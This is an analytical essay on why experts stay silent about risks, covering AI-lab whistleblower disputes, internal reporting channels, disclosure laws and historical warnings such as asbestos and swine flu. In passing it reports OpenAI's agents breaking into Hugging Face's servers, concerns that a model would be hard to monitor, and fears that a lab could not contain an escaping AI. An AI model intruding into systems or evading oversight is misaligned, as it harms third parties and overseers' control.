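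OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed that the three safety researchers it fired "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It later called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers denied wrongdoing. Two of them had worked on OpenAI's investigation of an attack in July, when OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the attack independently. He said OpenAI told him verbally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to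 outside safety organisations. He said he had never shared the company's intellectual property.

Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had opened an executive's email. She had needed access to the inbox for recruiting, and said she later asked the IT department to remove her access but nobody did. Forlini (2026) reports in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the three also denied, in a four-page letter published on 8 October, telling a news site about concerns that OpenAI's Astra model would be hard to monitor.

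OpenAI's explanations leave METR's role unclear. The company told Forlini that there had been a pattern of misconduct, but did not link the dismissals to METR. It told NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the researchers had broken its rules more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. This seems to mean that this work was part of the problem. METR declined to comment.

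All three had recently criticised AI development in public. How suspicious this looks depends on how many of their colleagues had done the same. If 10% of the safety staff had spoken out, the chance that three people picked at random would all be among them is 0.1³, or 0.1%. If 60% had, the chance is 0.6³, or about 22%. Many employees were posting similar criticism that September, so the true share may be closer to 60%. The three also worked together, so a single investigation could have led to all of them for reasons unrelated to their posts.

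Google had likewise accused Mitchell of mishandling confidential files. Employees who collect evidence for a warning, or who work closely with outside investigators, are more likely than most employees to break a rule about information. A company may therefore be telling the truth about a breach and still welcome it as a reason to dismiss someone. It would help to know whether OpenAI had dismissed less outspoken employees for similar breaches, but it has not published that information.

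In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) argue that the dismissals show why companies cannot be trusted to regulate themselves. Two days before the dismissals became public, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with independent auditors. All three writers support whistleblowers and do not claim to be neutral. A company can welcome auditors and punish staff who give them information without permission, without contradicting itself. But employees need to know which disclosures are allowed, and Korbak says that nobody told him what he had done wrong.

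In an internal memo that OpenAI gave to NPR, a research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader also agreed with the researchers' recommendations to keep working with outside evaluators, make sure that people can monitor advanced models, and keep the company's culture open. Wang said the message to people still at OpenAI was that they "could be next" if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups. Colleagues who believe her have a reason to keep quiet, even if the memo is true and the dismissals had other causes.

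### The lifetime clause at Google DeepMind

On 3 November 2026 the *Washington Post* reported that staff at Google DeepMind in Britain were protesting against a non-disparagement clause that would bind them for life after they left. Two researchers had resigned in October over Google's military work, which led colleagues to check their own contracts, according to *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (International Business Times UK, 2026). Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens of employees joined an internal discussion about the clause, and that some compared it to George Orwell's *1984*.

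Google told the *Post* that it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and did not plan to enforce the clause against former employees. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks* adds that Google had begun to leave the clause out of new contracts but had not changed the old ones. One anonymous employee replied, "If it's not enforceable, then the reason is to basically intimidate people."

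Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned on 20 October, had already decided to ignore the clause. She objected to Google's cloud computing contract with Israel, which she believed made the company complicit in the killing of civilians in Gaza. Google has said that the contract is not aimed at sensitive military work involving weapons or intelligence. In an interview for *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), Liguori said she had always been prepared for dismissal, but that a lawsuit from Google was a different kind of risk. In the same week as the *Post*'s report, a Google executive told the company's British staff that Google would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised the company.

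That promise protects former employees better than a statement that Google has no plans to enforce the clause, but not as well as a new contract would. A later manager could take a different view, and a former employee would need a lawyer to find out whether the promise was binding. OpenAI's experience suggests that a threat can work even if a company never carries it out. OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's vested equity, yet its exit agreements stayed largely hidden until 2024.

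### Internal channels and what staff say about them

Employees who cannot speak publicly may still be able to raise a concern inside the company. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy, published in January (OpenAI, 2026), lets staff go to a manager or to the human resources, compliance or legal department. Since April 2024 they have also been able to use an anonymous Integrity Line at any hour. The policy prohibits retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, including the US financial regulator and California's attorney general. Current and former employees may not reveal trade secrets, except in disclosures that the law protects.

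On paper this meets several of the requests in the Right to Warn letter. But reports of possible legal or policy violations go to the company's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams, with some passed on to a board committee. That is a sensible way to deal with a manager who breaks a rule, but it is less suitable when an employee thinks the company's whole strategy is reckless, because the people who receive her complaint work for the people who chose the strategy.

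An employee may also doubt that she would stay anonymous. AIWI reports that in February 2026 OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT that could search internal messages, emails and documents to work out who had access to leaked information. Looking for leakers is different from identifying people who use a hotline, but a nervous employee might worry that the company would do both.

Employees may keep quiet about their concerns to preserve their influence, even when they don't fear retaliation. For a 2024 study commissioned by the US State Department, staff at Gladstone AI spoke to more than 200 experts, including employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. One person worried that their laboratory was lax about safety because it did not want to slow down. Another thought that their laboratory could not contain a human-level AI that tried to escape, although the laboratory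 believed such an AI might come soon. Gladstone's chief executive, Jeremie Harris, told Perrigo that many of them expected to lose influence over later decisions if they went public.

These employees resemble the honest adviser in Morris's model, who hides what she knows so that people will listen to her later. A hotline and a ban on retaliation give them little protection, because a company can keep a critic on full pay and stop inviting her to meetings. They may be right to keep quiet to preserve their influence, since someone who stays may be able to delay a dangerous release. But Turner stayed for months to argue against the Pentagon contract, and Google still signed it.

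AIWI has also published case studies of six named whistleblowers at AI and other technology companies, including Gebru and Kokotajlo. All six tried internal channels before going outside the company, and all six cases led to some change there. Three later founded organisations that try to hold AI companies to account, and one still works for the company he criticised. AIWI also lists 16 cases from March 2025 to February 2026 in which insiders spoke to journalists anonymously. It says that in each case internal channels were missing, inadequate or part of the problem.

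### The people who leave no trace

Public cases make internal channels look worse than they are. Suppose 100 employees have a serious concern. Forty tell nobody, and 60 raise it internally. Managers satisfy 50 of those 60, and two of the other ten go to the press. Someone who studied only the two public cases would conclude that internal channels always fail, although they worked for 50 of the 60 people who used them. That person would also miss the 40 who kept quiet, some of whom may have been afraid.

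AIWI's collection has further biases. AIWI chose 22 cases from more than 70 it had reviewed, and it did not ask the companies to confirm the accounts. Whistleblowers who changed something are easier to find and more rewarding to write about, so the collection is not evidence that speaking out always works. OpenAI accounts for six of the 16 anonymous cases and xAI for five, possibly because those companies behaved worse, journalists paid more attention to them, or their staff were more willing to talk. Gladstone's interviews have a similar weakness. Harris called his team a "de-facto clearing house" for worried researchers, and those without concerns had less reason to contact it.

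OpenAI's decision to release its former employees is a rough test of how much the contracts had kept them from speaking. If the non-disparagement clause had been the main reason most of them kept quiet, many should have spoken once it was gone. Seven former OpenAI employees signed the Right to Warn letter, which came out about two weeks later. They were about 1.4% of the roughly 500 people the agreements had reportedly bound. A few others gave interviews or published essays in the following months, but most said nothing publicly. Some had left years earlier and knew little about the newest models, while others may have been satisfied with the company. Those with concerns were still subject to confidentiality terms, still owned equity and still needed to work in a small industry. Google's former employees can now make the same choice, though those with old contracts have only the company's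 promise not to sue them.

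## What silence costs early warning, and what reduces the cost

Suppose 100 experts study a technology, and 30 of them would be privately alarmed if it were dangerous, but only 10 if it were safe. A confidential survey of all 100 would easily distinguish the two cases. But if only one in ten alarmed experts speaks publicly, the public hears three warnings about a dangerous technology and one about a safe one. An observer who assumes that silent experts are unconcerned will think that 97 or 99 experts see no problem, and will feel reassured either way.

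Three warnings for a dangerous technology and one for a safe technology are averages, and chance can hide the difference. If each alarmed expert independently has a one in ten chance of speaking, a dangerous technology will draw no more than one warning 18% of the time, and a safe one will draw two or more 26% of the time. In about one in five comparisons between a dangerous technology and a safe one, the safe one will have drawn at least as many warnings.

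In practice, nobody knows what fraction of alarmed experts speak up, so observers can't reliably estimate from the number of warnings how many experts are alarmed. Three warnings could come from 30 alarmed experts of whom a tenth speak up, or from six of whom half do. If observers knew that the fraction was one in ten, they could multiply the number of warnings by ten to get a rough estimate.

Exaggeration also makes it hard to tell whether the danger is real. If every alarmed expert speaks, and half of the calm ones also warn because alarm brings them money or attention, the public hears 65 warnings when the danger is real (30 from alarmed experts and 35 from calm ones) and 55 when it is not (10 and 45). It feels alarmed either way. A mixture of silence and exaggeration can be worse than either alone. If one alarmed expert in ten speaks and one calm expert in ten exaggerates, the public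 hears ten warnings in both cases (3 + 7 or 1 + 9), so counting them is useless.

Officials can look at the evidence behind warnings as well as count them, and a single good observation ought to be enough to make them investigate.

### Asbestos and leaded petrol

In 1898 Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers and that its particles looked jagged and glass-like under a microscope. The British government decided to ban white asbestos in 1998. *Late lessons from early warnings*, published in 2001 by the European Environment Agency, an EU body, opens with this hundred-year delay. The agency collected 14 histories of hazards and asked when the first credible warning of each came, what the authorities did about it, and what losses resulted from their action or inaction.

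Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, one of the 14 histories, describe a series of warnings and weak responses:

| Year | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1906 | A London doctor tells a government inquiry about a patient who said that all nine of his workmates had died | The inquiry does not recognise asbestos as a cause of industrial disease |
| 1930 | A government study finds asbestosis, a lung disease, in about a quarter of 363 workers | Dust rules follow in 1931, but only two prosecutions by 1968 |
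| 1955 | Richard Doll finds ten times the expected rate of lung cancer in long-serving workers | The company's directors try to suppress the result, and the government waits 30 years to offer compensation |
| 1960 | Doctors in South Africa link asbestos to mesothelioma, a deadly cancer | A new dust limit in 1969 ignores cancer |

Asbestos kills slowly, which was part of the trouble. Lung cancer appears 20 to 25 years after a worker first breathes the dust, and mesothelioma after about 40. By the time researchers had counted the deaths, factories had usually become less dusty, and their owners could say the danger had passed. Gee and Greenberg cite an estimate that asbestos would kill 250,000 to 400,000 people in the EU over the following 35 years.

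Doctors already knew that lead was poisonous when leaded petrol went on sale in the 1920s, but the EU did not ban it until 2000. The European Environment Agency's *Costs, justice and innovation* values the resulting damage to children's intelligence at 4% to 6% of EU countries' GDP each year until the 1970s. That figure depends heavily on how economists discount income that a child will lose decades later. A loss of €1 in 30 years counts as about 6 cents today at the 10% discount rate that US economists used, but as 66 cents at the 1.4% rate behind the agency's estimate.

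Many of the people who gave these warnings suffered for it. Irving Selikoff, who studied asbestos in the United States, could not get access to company records, and an industry representative called him a "disturbing sore thumb". David Gee names him in a list of harassed "early warning scientists", along with several who studied leaded petrol. Gee counts lost funding, blocked publications, missed promotions and accusations of misconduct as harassment. His list also includes scientists who warned about genetically modified crops and whose findings other researchers strongly disputed, so harassment does not prove that a person was right. Gee accepts that supporting early warners would mean supporting some false alarms.

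### Whether more candour would have helped

Nobody silenced Lucy Deane, and two other women inspectors gave similar warnings in 1909 and 1910. Those later warnings appeared in annual reports that circulated widely among politicians, but officials ignored them without disputing them. Exxon's scientists also published some of their climate forecasts in journals that any government could read. If officials disregard clear warnings, persuading more experts to speak may achieve little.

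Suppose candour raises the chance of officials hearing a convincing warning from 30% to 90%, but they act on only one convincing warning in five. The chance of action then triples from 6% to 18%, which is still low.

With asbestos, though, the people who spoke first had the weakest evidence. Deane had no statistics, and the doctor in 1906 had only one patient's memory of his workmates. Insurers and employers knew more but shared less of it with the public. By 1918, insurance companies in the United States and Canada had seen enough to refuse cover to asbestos workers, and British factory owners could have counted their sick employees at any time. More candour from both groups would have made the inspectors' warnings much harder to ignore.

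Officials also act more readily when acting causes little disruption. In September 1854 the physician John Snow told the authorities in London that a water pump in Broad Street was spreading cholera. They removed its handle the next day, although most experts blamed bad air and the Royal College of Physicians had called Snow's theory "untenable". If he had been wrong, some Londoners would have walked further for water. By contrast, manufacturers were selling more than 100 products made with asbestos by the time of Deane's report, and a ban would have ruined them. A warning therefore has the best chance before an industry grows around the hazard, which is also when experts have the least evidence and the most reason to hesitate.

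Later warnings can still succeed if they come in a form that officials can use. The Reagan administration agreed to phase out leaded petrol after researchers measured how much lead lowered children's intelligence and economists calculated how much less those children would earn over their lifetimes.

### How the agency chose its cases

All 14 histories in the 2001 volume are missed warnings. The agency picked well-known hazards whose harm nobody doubted any more, so its collection cannot show how often early warnings turn out to be right. After a disaster, people can nearly always find someone who predicted it. The officials who heard the patient's story in 1906 may have thought it sounded like many others that came to nothing.

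The European Environment Agency acknowledged another possible bias, that most of its authors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman, who wrote about the ozone layer, had discovered the hole in it, and Greenberg had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. For the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013), the agency took advice on topics from several bodies, including an academy that Selikoff had co-founded. These people knew their subjects very well, but they were unlikely to conclude that the warnings had been excessive.

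Both volumes defend the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious or irreversible harm before they have strong proof of it. The principle had fierce critics. Prospect's *Over-precautionary tales* (2002), a review of the first volume, appeared under a line calling the principle "the cowardice of a pampered society".

The agency did look for false alarms in 2001. It invited industry representatives to submit examples, and they recommended an American publication that listed about 25. When the agency offered to print the strongest half dozen, the representatives declined.

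### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The second volume took up the question again. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation. (This is Steffen Foss Hansen, not the climate scientist James Hansen.) They counted a case as a false alarm only if a government had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67% or more, that the risk did not exist. Their verdicts were:

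| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| Governments never regulated | 11 | The measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing the risk could create another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon |
| False alarm | 4 | Swine flu in 1976 |

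Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between". They classed four of 88 cases as false alarms. That is less than 5%, but it doesn't measure how often warnings prove false, because they classed only 32 of the cases as either real risks or false alarms. Among those 32, one in eight was a false alarm. If all 11 unregulated alarms were also false, the share would be 15 out of 43, or 35%.

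The MMR vaccine shows why those 11 cases matter. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between the vaccine and autism, and frightened parents in Britain stopped having their children vaccinated. Large studies found no link, and ten of the study's 12 authors withdrew their support for its findings. This was a false alarm in the ordinary sense, but Hansen and Tickner don't count it among the four because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. Their definition makes sense for studying regulation, but a study of expert warnings should count the MMR case.

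Proving that something is harmless is also very hard. The International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category for substances that probably do not cause cancer in humans. A high standard of proof for false alarms will therefore leave many of them classed as unsettled. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) objects that an earlier version of the review set a low standard for real risks. It counted some as real because regulators had made deliberately pessimistic assumptions, or because nobody knew of a safe dose. Cox argues that even a nonexistent risk could meet these criteria.

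However, the list was biased in the critics' favour, because they had searched for the most foolish regulations they could find. Yet 28 of their examples, including acid rain, the ozone hole and second-hand smoke, seem to have been real dangers. Even if Cox is right about several of these, the critics were too quick to declare warnings false.

### The swine flu programme

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of flu, and one died. The strain resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. The experts President Gerald Ford consulted voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole country, and he asked Congress for $135 million.

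The epidemic never came. About 40 million people had received the vaccine when the government suspended the programme over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases, including six deaths. About one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people developed the disease, compared with less than one in a million other people. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed, bringing the programme's total cost to roughly $224 million.

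The vaccination programme may still have been a reasonable gamble. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If the vaccine would have prevented a loss of that size, the programme was worth the money as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 6%. Scientists at the time believed that every new strain had caused a major epidemic.

The government might have achieved the same protection more cheaply if the doubters had received a better hearing. One member of the official vaccine committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. The minutes record no real discussion of the idea, though a few members reportedly talked about it during a break and decided that the vaccine would take too long to distribute. A British team then gave the virus to six volunteers, and only four became ill, all mildly. When experts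 keep quiet, they can thus contribute to false alarms as well as missed warnings.

### Crying wolf

False alarms would do more harm if they led people to ignore later warnings. Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes an experiment in which people decided whether to salt roads, with advice based on the probability of freezing. Some participants received 45 recommendations to salt, 29 of them unnecessary, while others received 56, 38 of them unnecessary. The second group trusted the forecasts less and followed the advice less often, though the effect was moderate. The more cautious advice correctly predicted 18 freezes instead of 16, but this evidently did not make up for the nine extra false alarms.

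Evidence from real disasters about the effect of false alarms is mixed. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, a statistical study of American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004, found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings had been false. But Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, studied residents of the southeastern United States and found that a county's actual share of false alarms did not predict whether people took protective action. Residents' estimates of that share were unrelated to the actual figure, and they generally overestimated the warnings' accuracy.

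These results are difficult to reconcile, because people can hardly lose faith in warnings over false alarms they have not noticed. Places with many false alarms may have more deaths for a reason the statisticians did not measure, such as flimsier houses. Or people may say that they take shelter when they don't. *False Alarms and Missed Events* (Ripberger, Silva and colleagues, 2015) had already called the research on this question "incomplete and inconclusive".

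False alarms probably affect the general public less when they come from technology experts than when they come from a weather service. Residents learn within an hour or so whether a tornado has arrived, but a warning about a new technology may remain unsettled for decades, and it comes from one of many experts whose records few people follow. Colleagues and politicians remember for longer, so a false alarm may damage the credibility of the expert who raised it more than that of experts in general.

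### The warning about mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like left and right hands. All known life uses the same form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms, so immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it.

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, *Science*, December 2024) warned that an escaped mirror bacterium could kill people, spread among animals and plants, and damage ecosystems. It said that nobody should create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence emerged that they were safe.

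Some of the authors had been trying to build mirror cells themselves. According to Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*, they included recipients of a $3 million grant that the US National Science Foundation awarded in 2019 to design and build such cells. Kate Adamala, who had also worked towards mirror cells, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that she could now list the remaining steps, and that making one no longer depended on breakthroughs that might never happen.

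These scientists were warning against their own research, as the signatories of the Berg letter had done 50 years earlier, so it is hard to argue that they raised the alarm to protect their funding. They could have gained attention and new grants for studying the risk, but they gave up a goal that some of them had built a reputation on. In The Scientist's *Mirror Bacteria Research Poses Significant Risks, Dozens of Scientists Warn*, two of the people calling for a halt describe themselves as passionate defenders of scientific freedom who rarely ask for bans.

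The signatories also spoke in unusually favourable conditions. Nobody had made a mirror bacterium, no industry depended on one, and they could continue other work in synthetic biology. They published together, and the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies. An AI researcher who warns about her employer's main product has none of these advantages.

Even so, Stanford's *Potential risks of mirror life* (2024) records one author's worry that the report would add to public fear of biotechnology. The author still thought it better to discuss such fears openly, because bioengineers would one day build whole cells routinely.

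If everybody heeds the warning, scientists will not learn for certain whether a mirror bacterium would have been deadly. They can still test parts of the argument safely, for example by studying how immune cells respond to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce.

### Surveys, joint statements and independent money

An anonymous survey would have revealed 30 alarmed experts instead of three, or 10 instead of one. Reporting the results back to the experts may matter as much as telling the public. If each of the 30 thinks that only two or three colleagues agree, learning the true number could persuade some of them to speak. If experts had instead overestimated their colleagues' alarm, the results could lead some to warn less, which would be just as useful to outsiders. Michael and colleagues told language researchers how badly they had misjudged each other's views, but publishing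 that result does not alone show that anyone became more outspoken. A survey team could test this by telling a random half of its respondents what their colleagues think, then comparing how many public warnings each half gives.

Joint statements help in a different way, because nobody has to go first. In the earlier example of ten worried researchers, only one spoke, because the next most willing was waiting for two others. Suppose someone they trust collects signatures secretly and promises to publish a letter only if five people sign. The five most willing researchers need zero, two, two, three and four companions. Each will have four if the letter is published, so they can all sign. Once the letter is out, the sixth researcher has the five companions he needs, and the rest can follow one at a time.

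A signature on a joint letter reveals less than an independent opinion. Some people sign because their friends have, and a text that hundreds of people can accept may be vague. A thousand signatures on a letter about AI risk are good evidence that expressing concern has become acceptable, but weaker evidence that every signer has examined the argument.

Independent funding protects researchers whose findings an industry would dislike, but in two asbestos cases, access to data and the freedom to publish seem to have mattered more than who paid. The Rochdale asbestos factory's own investigators looked for lung cancer three times and failed to find evidence of it, and the company doctor admitted that he knew no statistics. Doll, an outside epidemiologist, found the danger after the same company asked him to look, and its directors could not stop him from publishing. When the industry refused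 to share its records with Selikoff, he used a trade union's.

Government and foundation funding creates its own pressures, so several funders with different interests are safer than one, provided none can veto a result.

Gee also suggests a European prize, judged by an independent body, for scientists who suffer harassment after a credible warning. American financial regulators already pay informants 10% to 30% of large fines, but someone who reports a danger that breaks no law gets nothing under that system, because there is no fine to share.

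### Laws on protected disclosure

Laws differ in how far they meet the Right to Warn signatories' complaint that whistleblower protections mostly cover illegal conduct.

The California Legislature's *California § 1107.1* (2025), in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced AI models from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a danger, or from using a contract to prevent the report. The employee may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with the power to investigate. *SB 53*, the bill that created these rules, also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and lets employees who win in court recover their legal fees.

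Under the law, a covered employee can report a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no rule. The California Legislature's *Labor Code section 1107* defines such a risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, or a cyberattack that an AI carries out without meaningful human oversight.

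SB 53's greatest limitation is whom it covers. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when they report a danger that breaks no law. Everyone else is protected only when reporting violations, and only if California law governs their contract. An engineer who discovers a catastrophic but lawful risk while working on advertising would probably not be protected for reporting it. Tech Policy Press' *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* calls the definition of covered staff unprecedented and too demanding. Ganz and Koch, in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, also find the protections inadequate as written, but think the state could compensate by interpreting them generously.

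The list of permitted recipients is also short, and it includes no journalists or independent evaluators. Tomek Korbak says OpenAI dismissed him over his communication with METR, an outside non-profit. He might have counted as a covered employee, but the new rules would not clearly have protected what he told METR.

British law is broader in some ways. The Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 protects company and government workers who reasonably believe that somebody's health or safety "is being or is likely to be endangered", whether or not anyone has broken the law. The word "likely" could be a problem for a researcher who puts the chance of disaster at 10%. Workers also take more risk if they report to anyone other than their employer or a designated public body. The Act voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, so Google DeepMind's lifetime clause should not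 stop a British researcher from reporting a danger through the proper channels, though it could still discourage ordinary public criticism.

The EU's 2019 whistleblower directive mainly protects people who report breaches of EU law, including acts that defeat a law's purpose. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report breaches of the Act itself. Because the Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, ignoring such a risk may be a breach. The directive does not cover dangers that the law does not address. It does allow people to go public about a breach if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent.

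The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a US Senate bill with sponsors from both parties, would go further than California's law. It would protect current and former AI staff who report violations of law or a failure to respond to a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security, according to *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), published by Senator Chris Coons's office. Employees could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own managers, and those who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double the pay they had lost. Twenty-two organisations have backed the bill, but as of June 2026 it had not moved beyond the committee it was referred to in May 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*. It will lapse when the current session ends in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

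The experience of American government scientists suggests that such laws leave much of the problem untouched. Since 1989 a federal statute has protected government employees who disclose a significant and specific danger to public health or safety, even if they are mistaken. Yet most of the federal climate scientists who answered the 2007 survey had experienced interference. The statute forbids officials to dismiss or demote a scientist for a protected disclosure, but it does not stop them from editing her report or sending journalists to a colleague whose views suit them better.
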